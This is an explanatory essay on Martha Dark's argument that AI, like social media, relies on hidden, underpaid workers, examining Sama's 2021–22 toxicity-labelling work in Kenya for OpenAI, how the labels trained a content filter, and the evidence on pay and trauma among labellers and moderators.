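# Martha Dark on the hidden human labour behind AI training and data labelling

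## The work that Sama employees in Kenya did for OpenAI

Martha Dark is a co-founder and co-executive director of Foxglove, a British non-profit that challenges large technology companies and governments. She set it up in 2019 with Cori Crider, a former colleague at the human rights charity Reprieve, and the public lawyer Rosa Curling. Foxglove's *Who We Are* lists its methods as litigation, campaigning and communication. Its first legal case, according to Response-ability.tech's *Martha Dark*, concerned an algorithm that the British Home Office used on visa applications, but it began supporting Facebook's moderators early on. Foxglove backed moderators who sued the company in Ireland, and in November 2020, as Michigan Public (2020) reported, it organised an open letter in which more than 200 Facebook workers accused the company of making moderators return to the office during the pandemic.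 Curling told Wicker (2023), in *You can’t outsource responsibility*, that Foxglove chose lawsuits because, "bluntly, no one was suing them". In July 2023 Dark extended the criticism of Facebook to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, in a comment to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*.

Dark's criticism covers both content moderation and data labelling. Content moderation means reviewing what users post on a platform and removing what breaks its rules. Data labelling, also called annotation, means tagging text, images or video so that an AI system can learn from the tags. People who do either job are data workers. A technology company can employ them itself or, as a client company, buy their work from an outsourcing firm. Here the client company was OpenAI and the outsourcing firm was Sama, which has its headquarters in San Francisco and employs people in Kenya, Uganda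 and India. The Kenyans on the project often call themselves moderators, and many journalists call them that too, but their work for OpenAI was data labelling and did not involve removing content from any platform.

The project ran from November 2021 to March 2022, and the conditions described here apply only to that period. Sama gave up its last moderation contract in March 2023. Fairwork (2025), a project that scores employers on working conditions, has since found some improvements at the firm, along with gaps in areas such as living wages and job security.

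### How labelled text becomes a filter

OpenAI needed the labels because GPT-3, the model that came before ChatGPT, reproduced violent, sexist and racist language from its training data, which consisted of hundreds of billions of words from the internet. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation for Time magazine, estimated that a team of hundreds would have needed decades to read through the data and clean it by hand. OpenAI turned instead to a toxicity filter, a second model that learns from labelled examples to detect harmful text. Social media companies had already built similar detectors.

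OpenAI's researchers published their method for detecting undesired content in August 2022, in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). They thank "data workers" but name no outsourcing firm, so the paper documents OpenAI's method well but is poor evidence of Sama's exact share in the work.

The first step is to collect passages from the web, from the text that customers send to OpenAI's models, and from language models that the researchers prompt to write harmful text. Harmful text is rare in ordinary traffic, and only 0.04% of the prompts the researchers sampled included self-harm. To avoid paying people to read mostly harmless passages, the researchers use an early version of the filter to score the traffic, then send out the passages it scores as probably harmful or borderline. In their test, about 40% of the passages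 chosen this way received at least one harmful label, against 3.4% of passages picked at random. This saves a great deal of labelling, but the better the selection works, the more of a labeller's day consists of harmful text. The mix in Sama's batches may have differed from that in this experiment.

Next, people label each passage by answering eight yes-or-no questions, one for each of five broad categories (sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories. For an invented passage such as "Park in my space again and I'll punch you", a labeller would answer yes for violence, since this is a threat, and no for extremely graphic violence, sexual content and self-harm. Harassment is harder to judge. A news report that a man had threatened to punch his neighbour over a parking space would get a no for violence, because it describes a threat neutrally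 rather than making one. OpenAI's staff audited samples of the labels and held regular sessions with the labellers on unclear cases.

The researchers then build the filter from a small language model, giving it eight outputs, each a score for one category. During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the human answers and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the difference. After enough examples, the filter gives the parking threat a high score for violence, and does the same for threats that no person labelled. One of the paper's experiments shows how much the filter depends on the human answers. On a measure of detection where 1 is perfect, a filter trained on public and synthetic examples scored 0.086 for self-harm. When the researchers added 60,000 labelled passages from real traffic, the score rose to 0.621.

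The finished filter can check a chatbot's reply before the user sees it and block the reply if a score passes a threshold. It can also pick out harmful passages in a training dataset before the next model learns from them. OpenAI confirmed to Time that the Kenyan employees' work contributed to both uses.

### Contracts, passages and quotas

Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI, including payslips, and interviewed four workers from the project, who asked for anonymity because they feared for their livelihoods. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, and sent it tens of thousands of passages. Both companies say OpenAI did not pay the full amount because the contracts ended early. OpenAI puts the final value at about $150,000.

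Around three dozen workers were split into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a podcast based on interviews with named workers, gives the number as about 50. Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, bestiality, murder, suicide and torture in graphic detail. Labelling them often required judgement. In March 2022 one worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if a character did not consent at first but later seemed to take part willingly. Perrigo found no reply in the document.

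Three workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama's spokesperson said the number was 70. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A nine-hour shift, breaks included, allows a little over two minutes per passage for 250 passages and nearly eight for 70. Workers told The Wall Street Journal that the passages were a sentence or two long at first and grew to five or six paragraphs, which may partly explain the disagreement. OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets.

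### Who got the $12.50

Under the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material, and commission for speed and accuracy. Perrigo calculated that this came to between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and that the senior staff who checked the labels could earn up to $2. Sama's spokesperson gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 after tax and declined to say which jobs paid the higher amounts. In TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, Richard Mathenge, who led one of the teams, put the pay at about $1 an hour, and sometimes less. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time was $1.52 an hour.

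At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. If Sama paid one worker an hour's wage for each of those hours, the workers' share was as follows.

| Take-home pay per hour | Whose figure | Pay for 16,000 hours | Share of the $12.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.32 | Perrigo, lowest | $21,120 | 10.6% |
| $2.00 | Perrigo, highest | $32,000 | 16.0% |
| $1.46 | Sama's spokesperson, lowest | $23,360 | 11.7% |
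| $3.74 | Sama's spokesperson, highest | $59,840 | 29.9% |

With OpenAI's lower total of $150,000, the hours fall to 12,000 but the percentages stay the same. Sama objected that the $12.50 had to cover all its costs: infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders as well as labellers. The take-home figures are also after tax. For both reasons, the table doesn't measure Sama's profit.

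That calculation may also put the workers' share too low. Thirty-six people on 45-hour weeks would work 12,000 hours in less than eight weeks, but the project lasted between four and five months, so Sama probably billed fewer hours than its staff worked. Based on monthly pay instead, 36 people earning $240 a month for five months would make about $43,000 before tax and commission, or 29% of $150,000. On either calculation, most of OpenAI's money did not go to the labellers' wages. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not known how small a fraction the workers received.

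Sama (2022) also defended its pay in a public statement on content moderation, later updated, saying that its moderators earn three times the minimum wage and twice the living wage in Kenya. The statement does not mention OpenAI, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the pay reported for the OpenAI project. Three times the receptionist's minimum wage would be $4.56, well above the top of the range that Sama's spokesperson gave to Time, so the company must have been using a lower minimum wage or referring to different jobs.

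### Warnings, counselling and lasting harm

In July 2023 Mathenge and three other former workers, Mophat Okinyi, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya, petitioned Kenya's parliament, with Foxglove's backing, for an investigation and changes in the law. According to Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*, they wrote that Sama had hired them on temporary contracts that "did not describe sufficiently the nature of the job".

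Sama denies that it hired people under false pretences and says that recruiters gave candidates examples of the content from the first interview onwards. That answer concerns people recruited as content moderators, but Sama moved at least two of the petitioners to the OpenAI project from other work. Mathenge had been labelling laser scans for self-driving cars, and Mulinya's team had been labelling street scenes. Examples given at a first interview for that sort of work would hardly have prepared anyone for descriptions of child abuse. Markov and colleagues write that counsellors vetted all of OpenAI's annotators, who learned of the risks before they agreed to take part and could opt out at any time. If this was meant to include Sama's staff, it contradicts the petition.

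The petitioners also wrote that they had no psychosocial support throughout the contract. Taken literally, this goes further than what some of them told reporters. Okinyi told The Wall Street Journal that he attended sessions where the counsellor asked how his day had been and what his plans were. Mathenge told TheWrap that the counsellor seemed unqualified. All four of Perrigo's interviewees said they had a right to counselling, but that sessions were rare, because of the pressure to produce, and did not help. Two said they could attend only in groups. These accounts better support the complaint that Sama's counselling was hard to get and of little use.

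Sama disputes that too. Its spokesperson told Time that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups, and told The Wall Street Journal that the company's leaders had not known of the project's psychological effects. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for workers' pay and mental health support. It said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited workers' exposure to explicit material and let them refuse tasks without penalty.

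Kairu said he had nightmares, became afraid of people, and asked his brother to sit with him before he slept. Okinyi said he stopped wanting to be near his young stepdaughter because of what he had been reading, and that his wife left him. He told TheWrap that he had experienced insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks, and was still struggling with trauma. The petitioners listed PTSD (post-traumatic stress disorder, a lasting psychiatric condition that can follow exposure to violence or abuse, including recorded material) among their illnesses. These are the workers' own accounts, with no published medical records to support them, and no court had examined them. Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content* noted that the petitioners had yet to sue either company. OpenAI told ITWeb Africa that the work was "challenging" and the workers' efforts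 "immensely valuable", but did not respond to the specific claims about their health. Mathenge and Okinyi both say they are proud of having made ChatGPT safer.

### Sama's withdrawal

The contracts ended over a separate pilot project, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT, in which Sama collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI. Sama began the project in February 2022 and delivered 1,400 images for $787.50. According to a billing document that Perrigo saw, some carried OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories only after the work began, that Sama's East African team objected immediately, and that the company then cancelled all its work for OpenAI. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted material of that kind and had not opened the images.

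Four employees remember their managers giving a different explanation, a Time article of 14 February about the Facebook moderators whom Sama employed in Nairobi. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Both explanations could be true, and the dates do not show which mattered more. Sama delivered its last labelled text in March 2022, eight months before the contracts were due to end.

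Not all the workers welcomed the decision. At a meeting in late February, Sama's human resources staff told them that the company no longer wanted to expose them to such content. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one worker told Perrigo. Some lost their jobs. Most moved to other Sama projects that paid less and did not include the $70 bonus.

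## Dark's argument that AI repeats the labour model of social media

In July 2023, about a week after the former Sama workers petitioned Kenya's parliament, Dark told ITWeb Africa that ChatGPT's success, "like Facebook before it", was "built on an army of hidden and underpaid people" who sifted through toxic content to make the service safe. She praised the content moderators' union that was forming in Kenya and said Foxglove hoped Kenyan MPs would reform outsourcing. This comment of about 100 words is almost all of her public record on data labelling.

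The rest is one line in a 2023 essay about contract workers in the tech industry, which Dark wrote for Stanford Social Innovation Review with Catherine Bracy of TechEquity Collaborative, an American campaign group. The essay's examples of "ghost work" include tagging content and interacting with large language models for pennies or less per task. The term comes from Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility*, they use it for the undervalued human labour behind automated websites and apps. The line summarises TechEquity's research, and Bracy and Dark both signed the essay, so none of it can be attributed to Dark alone. Cori Crider, rather than Dark, was the guest from Foxglove's founding team when Computer Says Maybe's podcast *The Human in the Loop* discussed jobs in the AI supply chain.

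Readers therefore have to assemble Dark's full argument about AI from her remarks on social media moderators. It has four steps, which she hasn't set out together in one place.

### The argument step by step

Dark's argument starts from the claim that Facebook and ChatGPT are safe for their users only because other people look at the harmful material. Bracy and Dark put this most strongly for Facebook and its rivals: "there is no social media without content moderation". The claim has to be weaker for ChatGPT, because a language model can run without a toxicity filter if its owner accepts the kind of output that GPT-3 produced.

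Dark also argues that outsourcing hides these workers, but she says this about moderators. In the European AI Fund's 2022 *Interview with Martha Dark, Foxglove*, she said that non-disclosure agreements "essentially gagged" Facebook's moderators and were meant to stop them from discussing their work even with their families. Bracy and Dark add that Facebook will not say how many moderators it relies on, and that contract workers are often not allowed to name the client company on their CVs.

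Others have made the same claim about data labelling. Mark Graham, a professor at Oxford, says in the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI* that companies often deliberately conceal this work. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* reports that labellers often do not know whom they are labelling for. At Sama, however, workers knew they were labelling for OpenAI and sent questions to its researchers.

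Facebook's owner, Meta, defends the secrecy in *Facebook facing lawsuits in Ghana over impact of extreme content on moderators*, a Guardian investigation from April 2025 reprinted by MyJoyOnline. The company says confidentiality agreements protect users' information and moderators' safety, and that moderators may still talk to doctors and counsellors. This is a fair reason to keep quiet about what users post, but it does much less to explain why moderators in Ghana, according to Foxglove researcher Michaela Chen, had to keep secret even that they worked for Meta.

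The third step is that hiding the workers keeps their pay low and distances the client company from responsibility. Dark explicitly states only the part about responsibility. In December 2024, after a Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed PTSD and other conditions in former Facebook moderators, she said that "Facebook is responsible", although Sama had employed them. Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, quotes her as saying that the work had traumatised all of the "hundreds" of moderators tested. The psychiatrist had assessed 144 people, all volunteers from among the 185 who were suing. Joan Kinyua, a Kenyan organiser of data workers, makes the same point about AI companies' responsibility in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), where she urges workers to name the client companies in public.

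Dark says that the workers are hidden and underpaid, but she doesn't say that they are underpaid because they are hidden. An obvious alternative explanation is that jobs are scarce, so firms can fill them at low pay whether or not the public knows about them. Evidence from Ghana fits both explanations. Moderators' contracts in Accra still started at about £64 a month before bonuses years after the press had exposed conditions in Kenya, which suggests that publicity doesn't raise pay. But Meta had kept the Accra site secret until shortly before then, so secrecy could also explain the low pay. Teleperformance, which owns the outsourcing firm there, said that pay with allowances came to roughly ten times the minimum wage for local staff.

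In her remarks on Ghana, Dark links pay to harm, which she does not do in her statement on ChatGPT. She told AFP, in eNCA's *Lawyers probe 'dire' conditions for Meta content moderators in Ghana*, that low base pay and an "opaque" bonus system push moderators "to look at more and more content". The OpenAI project had a similar incentive, since Sama paid its labellers commission for speed.

The last step in Dark's argument, and the one she states most often, is that organised workers and the law can change all this. She told the European AI Fund that Foxglove's founders saw the power of tech workers as a "major strategic check" on the platforms, and that law has a role but only "a large movement" can bring change. Bracy and Dark argue against relying on goodwill, noting that TechEquity sent hundreds of companies a voluntary standard for the treatment of contract workers and only one signed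 it.

### Where labelling resembles moderation

The comparison is strongest at Sama, whose labellers in Kenya read passages for OpenAI while other employees in Nairobi moderated Facebook. OpenAI also took the idea for its filter from companies like Facebook, according to Perrigo. Platforms often employ moderators both to remove posts and to train AI systems to do the same.

Many of the workers see themselves as one group. In May 2023, Time reported that people who had worked for outsourcing firms on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT had voted to register a single union. Mathenge, who had led one of the OpenAI teams, said that the workers behind AI "were treated as different and less than moderators", as Harrison Dupré quoted in Futurism. In Mathenge's view, labellers had yet to be recognised as the moderators' equals.

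Sama's later history supports Dark's argument more strongly than the evidence available in 2023. Tech-ish, a Kenyan technology site, reports that the firm "leaned fully into data annotation" after it gave up moderation. Early in 2026, some of its labellers told Swedish newspapers that they had to watch intimate footage recorded by Meta's smart glasses, including people having sex. Less than two months later, Meta ended its contract with Sama, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Sama then laid off 1,108 people, more than four times as many as when it stopped moderating Facebook.

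According to *Kenyan firm sacks more than 1,000 workers after losing Meta contract* (Booth, 2026), Meta said that users had consented to human review and that Sama did not meet its standards, while Sama said that its staff received living wages, full benefits and on-site counselling. The workers' job insecurity closely resembles that of content moderators, since the same client dropped the same outsourcing firm and, according to a group advising the workers, they had six days' notice. The two cases are less alike on trauma, because this footage was private rather than violent.

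Some labelling involves images as graphic as anything on Facebook. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told AFP (2025) that labellers zoom in on crime-scene images of dead people and trace the wounds to train an AI system to write autopsy reports. He said they had no mental health support.

### Where the comparison weakens

The work for OpenAI lasted only a few months, whereas the Facebook moderators now suing in Kenya worked for Sama at various times between 2019 and 2023. A short project limits how much harmful material each worker sees, which weakens Dark's comparison on harm. It also leaves workers without a job sooner, which strengthens the comparison on job insecurity.

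Human review of ChatGPT continued after 2022. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people still read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information. This shows a continuing demand for human readers, though it mainly raises a privacy concern.

Dark's statement does not mention that the material also differed. OpenAI's labellers read text, while the first video that Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator at Sama, remembers reviewing was a livestream of a beheading. This difference matters for judging the OpenAI project, but Kanyugi's account shows that it does not hold for data labelling in general.

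A larger difference is that labels can be reused. Moderators face new posts every day for as long as the platform exists, but once a labeller's answers have trained a good enough filter, a few months of unpleasant work may spare many other people years of it.

Automation has already taken over much of the moderation work on social media. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, and *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) cites the company's figure that automated systems removed over 97% of them. That leaves up to 5.6 million videos, or about 62,000 a day, that were not removed automatically. Moderators also watched videos that they decided to leave up, which this count excludes. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that language models took over roughly half of Meta's requests for human review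 in 2025, and that the company is aiming for more than 90% for some types of content.

Meta and its employees disagree about how well the systems work. Meta says they make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the change had been "a mess", with systems that miss nuance, especially in languages other than English. Both accounts could be true, since average performance can improve while the systems do badly in smaller languages. But the dispute is about accuracy, and even an inaccurate filter can reduce the number of people who have to watch beheadings.

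In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, Heer (2026) quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who accuses critics of inconsistency because they object to the trauma when people moderate and to the lost jobs when AI does it, "traumatising nobody". Dark seems to have made no public statement about AI replacing moderators, so the charge does not apply to her. Arthur also leaves out the people who label the examples, who see more harmful text when a filter picks their passages, as OpenAI's did. Automation can reduce total exposure while concentrating what remains on a small group, the one Dark was talking about in 2023.

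### Whether the jobs are better than none

The main case against Dark is that people want these jobs. News and Letters' *Data Workers Fight Back* reports that after one data worker described the psychological damage in a television documentary, viewers contacted her to ask how they could get hired. She put this down to desperation, but someone who applies after seeing the documentary has presumably judged the alternatives to be worse.

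Sama can also argue that it offers more than most employers in the business. It calls itself an "ethical AI" company and says it has helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023) repeats that figure. The Futures Centre lists Sama among a few firms that say they give labellers benefits usually reserved for employees, while most labellers are gig workers with no social security. Some workers were sorry to lose the income when Sama ended the OpenAI project.

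Workers can also lose their jobs when the client company comes under pressure. By Foxglove's own account in *Meta has transplanted Facebook content moderation to Ghana* (2025), it backed more than 180 moderators who challenged their dismissal, a Kenyan court ordered that their contracts stay in place, and Meta left Kenya. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) says that conditions are even worse in Ghana, where the work went. A critic could fairly say that Kenya lost the jobs despite the campaign's success in court.

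Parts of this case are weaker than they look. The 50,000 figure comes from Sama itself, and it doesn't show how those people would have fared without the company. In Kenya, the dismissals came before the lawsuit challenging them, so the lawsuit did not cause those 260 job losses, although it may have helped drive away work that Meta had meant to keep in the country with another firm. Applicants can also weigh up a job only if they know what it is. Motaung believed that Sama had recruited him as an IT administrator, and the ChatGPT petitioners made a similar complaint about their contracts.

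Kenyan workers have answered the argument themselves. In May 2024, during a state visit by Kenya's president to Washington, 97 data workers in Nairobi sent President Biden an open letter about a planned trade deal. In Foxglove's *We need jobs*, Kauna Malgwi of the moderators' union explained their position: "Everyone wants to see more jobs in Kenya – but not at any cost." Kinyua, who joined the same campaign as a representative of Remotasks workers, complained that the labelling platform's closure had taken away their livelihoods. Neither wanted the work to disappear. Foxglove coordinated the letter, and its 97 signatories cannot speak for everyone in the trade, but they had done the work themselves and knew the effects of losing it.

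Dark doesn't call for an end to the work either. She told AFP that moderators can do it safely if they have "proper psychiatric care" and limits on exposure like those for Irish police who investigate child abuse. Sama's defenders can be right that the job is better than unemployment even if Dark is right that it should be done under better conditions. Their disagreement is about whether client companies would pay for those conditions or take the work elsewhere.

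Based on the two estimates of total wages given earlier, doubling the labellers' pay on the OpenAI project would have added only between $17,000 and $43,000 to a bill of $150,000. A company that needs thousands of moderators for years stands to save far more by moving, as Meta did.

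## How strong the evidence is on low pay and trauma

Whether improving conditions is worth the cost depends on how bad they are now. Dark said that the workers behind ChatGPT were underpaid and that moderating Facebook had traumatised the people who did it. Evidence supports both claims, but much of it comes from small groups of volunteers, and the evidence on trauma is mostly about moderators rather than labellers.

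### Pay compared with the legal minimum

Dark did not say what she was comparing the workers' pay with. If she meant the legal minimum, recent evidence mostly contradicts her. Fairwork (2025) confirmed that Sama pays its staff in Kenya and Uganda more than the minimum wage. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of Kenyan data workers, run jointly with the Data Labelers Association. Of the 57 people who completed it, 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. The respondents volunteered and answered while Sama was laying off staff, and in a sample this small a few people can change the percentages noticeably.

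How far Sama's pay exceeds the minimum wage depends on which minimum is used. *'They should care about us'*, in The Christian Science Monitor, puts the pay of Facebook moderators in Nairobi at $429 a month and reports Sama's claim that its Kenyan salaries were four times the local minimum wage. If Sama meant that salary, the minimum was about $107 a month. But the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi comes to about $300 for a month of 22 nine-hour shifts, and $429 is less than one and a half times that.

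Unpaid hours also complicate the comparison. Workers told Fairwork that time spent correcting tasks and attending meetings and wellness sessions could go unpaid. Sama changed its overtime policy to count these activities after Fairwork raised the problem.

### Pay compared with a living wage

Some of Sama's staff earned less than the company's own estimate of a living wage, which should cover a decent standard of living for a worker and their family. Sama put that wage at 27,469 shillings ($201) a month for Kenya in 2022. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues visited three of its centres in Kenya and Uganda in spring 2023, as they report in *The poverty of ethical AI* (2023). One Kenyan labeller showed them a payslip with base pay of 23,805 shillings, 13% below Sama's figure, and another said that newcomers started on 20,000. A senior manager replied that everyone reached the living wage if benefits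 and bonuses were included.

The researchers interviewed 46 workers and managers at the centres, and Sama arranged most of the interviews. People chosen by their employer are likely to view it more favourably than average, so their complaints carry some weight. The researchers also found current and former employees without Sama's help, some of whom had lost their jobs and so may have been more critical of it. Workers who had been at other outsourcing firms said Sama was among the better employers, and one manager estimated it paid 10–15% above the market rate. This is a reasonable defence of Sama, but it also suggests that other firms in the trade pay even less.

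The same fieldwork formed part of Fairwork's first assessment of Sama, so the two are not independent. In 2023 Fairwork gave Sama no points out of ten, then raised the score to five after the company supplied more evidence and made or promised 24 changes. In 2025 the score was three.

This drop does not show that conditions got worse. Fairwork gave credit for some promises in 2023, but in 2025 it counted only what Sama had put into practice, and it could not confirm seven of the 24 changes. A missing point means that Fairwork lacked evidence, not that it had proved a breach. Some conditions had improved. Fixed-term contracts, for example, now last as long as the project, whereas most workers interviewed in 2023 had contracts of one to three months. But Sama still offers labellers no permanent contracts and can leave them "on the bench" without pay between projects.

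Sama lost its Fairwork point for paying a living wage because the company leaves out dependants when it calculates the cost of food. Its lowest monthly salary in Kenya rose to 30,805 shillings ($238) in August 2025, which is still below independent estimates that include dependants. Fairwork based its findings on company documents, meetings with managers and interviews with 32 workers. Sama refused to let Fairwork visit its sites or survey the whole company, so Fairwork found the workers through unions, its own contacts and a public call, which people with grievances are more likely to answer.

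WageIndicator used a stricter test, the "Living Tariff", which adds costs that self-employed workers must cover, such as insurance and internet access. Only two in ten men and no women reached it. This is a fair standard for freelancers but too demanding for people who work in Sama's offices. On average, the women had earned about 21,850 shillings from their main platform or employer in the previous month, and the men about 26,100. Both figures are below Sama's lowest salary, although WageIndicator did not adjust them for hours worked.

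### Pay compared with other jobs and with the client's price

The best evidence in Sama's favour is a randomised trial. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, followed 1,115 young people who had applied for Sama's training. They randomly assigned 286 to a ten-day course and 548 to the course plus a referral for a job at Sama, and left 281 as a control group. Because referrals were assigned at random, ambition or education cannot easily explain later differences between the groups.

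About two and a half years later, people in the referral group earned 37% more than the control group, which averaged 13,440 shillings a month. Their unemployment rate was ten percentage points lower, and they rated their lives half a point higher on a 0-to-10 scale. The course alone had no clear effect on earnings or employment, so the benefit came from the job. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* adds that earnings rose by 60% for women and 26% for men, and that the referral group's income held up after the first Covid restrictions while the control group's fell.

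Only about half of the referral group ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was probably about twice the group's average. But the group also worked 22% more hours than the control group, so average hourly earnings rose by only about 12%. Most of the benefit came from working more hours rather than from better hourly pay.

Sama was a partner in the research, but random assignment makes the trial much stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the interviews. The trial ended in 2020, before the OpenAI project, and the jobs involved tasks such as tagging images and classifying data. It measured earnings, savings and life satisfaction rather than symptoms of trauma. Its results don't conflict with the findings on living wages, because a job can pay far better than the alternatives and still not support a family.

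Comparing wages with the client's price shows whether there was money to pay more. On the OpenAI project there was, because most of the client's money did not go to the labellers' wages. This supports Dark's complaint about how the money was divided, but we can't tell from one contract what other clients pay. Overall, the claim that labellers are "underpaid" is well supported if it means they earn less than a family needs, but hard to defend if it means less than the legal minimum or less than the same people could earn elsewhere.

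### Diagnoses and surveys of moderators

The most serious findings on trauma come from the lawsuit by former Facebook moderators in Kenya. Stockwell reports that the psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya assessed 144 volunteers and found that 81%, or about 117 people, had severe PTSD. That would be 63% of all the claimants even if none of the other 41 had it. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, Kanyanya said in an affidavit that many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating.

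A psychiatrist's diagnosis is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, but these people were suing over their health, and those who felt worst had the most reason to join the case and volunteer for assessment. Many had lost their jobs, which can also cause depression. Without records from before the job, or a comparison group of similar people in other work, the diagnoses cannot show how much of the illness came from the videos. They are good evidence that many claimants were seriously ill, but not of how common PTSD is among moderators in general.

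Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, surveyed a wider group of 134 current and former moderators in Africa, most of whom had worked on TikTok or Meta's platforms. On a ten-question scale of psychological distress, 55% scored as moderate-to-severe or severe. The average score was 21.9, about twice the 10.7 that an earlier study found among moderators in other regions. But the researchers, who include Kauna Malgwi of the moderators' union, recruited through moderators' online groups, while the earlier study recruited from a technology company's pool of moderators. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in who was willing to answer.

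Former TikTok moderators were more distressed than current ones. The researchers see this as a sign of lasting harm, though the most distressed people may have been the first to leave. Former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower for distress than those who had not, which suggests that unemployment matters too. More frequent exposure to harmful content was still linked to higher distress after the researchers allowed for these factors. In 15 follow-up interviews, moderators also blamed expired work permits, low pay and company counsellors who they believed had repeated private conversations to managers.

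Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) covers labellers as well as moderators. Equidem, a human rights organisation, interviewed 113 workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, though its own summary also lists Ghana. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* says that 42 of them worked for firms subcontracted by Meta, 24 by TikTok's owner ByteDance and 17 by OpenAI. The interviewees described PTSD, depression, insomnia and suicidal thoughts.

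Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that Equidem counted 60 incidents of psychological harm among 76 workers. One person can report several incidents, so this does not mean that 79% of the workers were harmed. The interviews show what kinds of harm data workers can suffer, but they do not establish how common that harm is.

The details also need care. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025), a commentary by one of Equidem's investigators, quotes a Colombian moderator who reviewed 700 to 1,000 cases a shift at 7 to 12 seconds each. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take less than three and a half hours, so the account is incomplete.

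OpenAI replied that it had investigated the claims and found no evidence for them (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). Meta said it requires outsourcing firms to provide trained support on site at all hours. Equidem gave the workers pseudonyms to protect them from retaliation, which makes it hard for outsiders to settle the disagreement.

### What a comparison group adds

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, studied 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labellers and technical support workers who did not expect to see disturbing material. The two Seattle groups were similar in age, education, income and working hours. Everyone filled in questionnaires, and trained clinical interviewers also assessed the people in Seattle. The results for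 PTSD vary greatly with the group and the method:

| Group | Method | Share with PTSD |
|---|---|---|
| 144 claimants in Kenya | Psychiatrist's assessment | 81%, all severe |
| 166 moderators in four countries | Questionnaire | 26%, probable |
| 19 moderators in Seattle | Questionnaire | 26%, probable |
| The same 19 moderators | Clinical interview | 5% (one person) |
| 26 labellers and support staff in Seattle | Questionnaire | 15%, probable |
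| The same 26 workers | Clinical interview | None |

The PTSD rate among the same 19 people was 26% or 5%, depending on the method, which is a reason for caution about surveys that rely only on questionnaires. The low rate in Seattle does not refute the Kenyan diagnoses, because the conditions were different. Most of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, and on average they spent under five hours a day on disturbing material.

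The clearer difference was in depression. Eleven of the 19 moderators had suffered major depression in the past, compared with seven of the 26 other workers. Three moderators had a current mood disorder and none of the others did, although this difference was no longer significant three months later. The comparison group had more problems with alcohol. Gauthier and colleagues say their results do not prove that moderation caused the illness, and with only 45 people, one or two cases can change a result.

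Moderators who rated their workplace culture as poor tended to be more depressed. Daily hours of exposure did not predict symptoms, but most participants had similar, limited hours, so the study could easily have missed an effect. The findings are consistent with Dark's view that better care and limits on exposure can make the work safer, but the study did not test that view.

### How far the findings apply to labelling

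The evidence about people who label toxic text, as on the OpenAI project, comes mainly from their own accounts. The standard American psychiatric diagnostic manual lists repeated exposure to details of traumatic events through electronic media at work as a possible cause of PTSD, so reading about abuse all day could qualify. But none of these studies reports results for text labellers separately, so they cannot show whether reading such material is less harmful than watching it.

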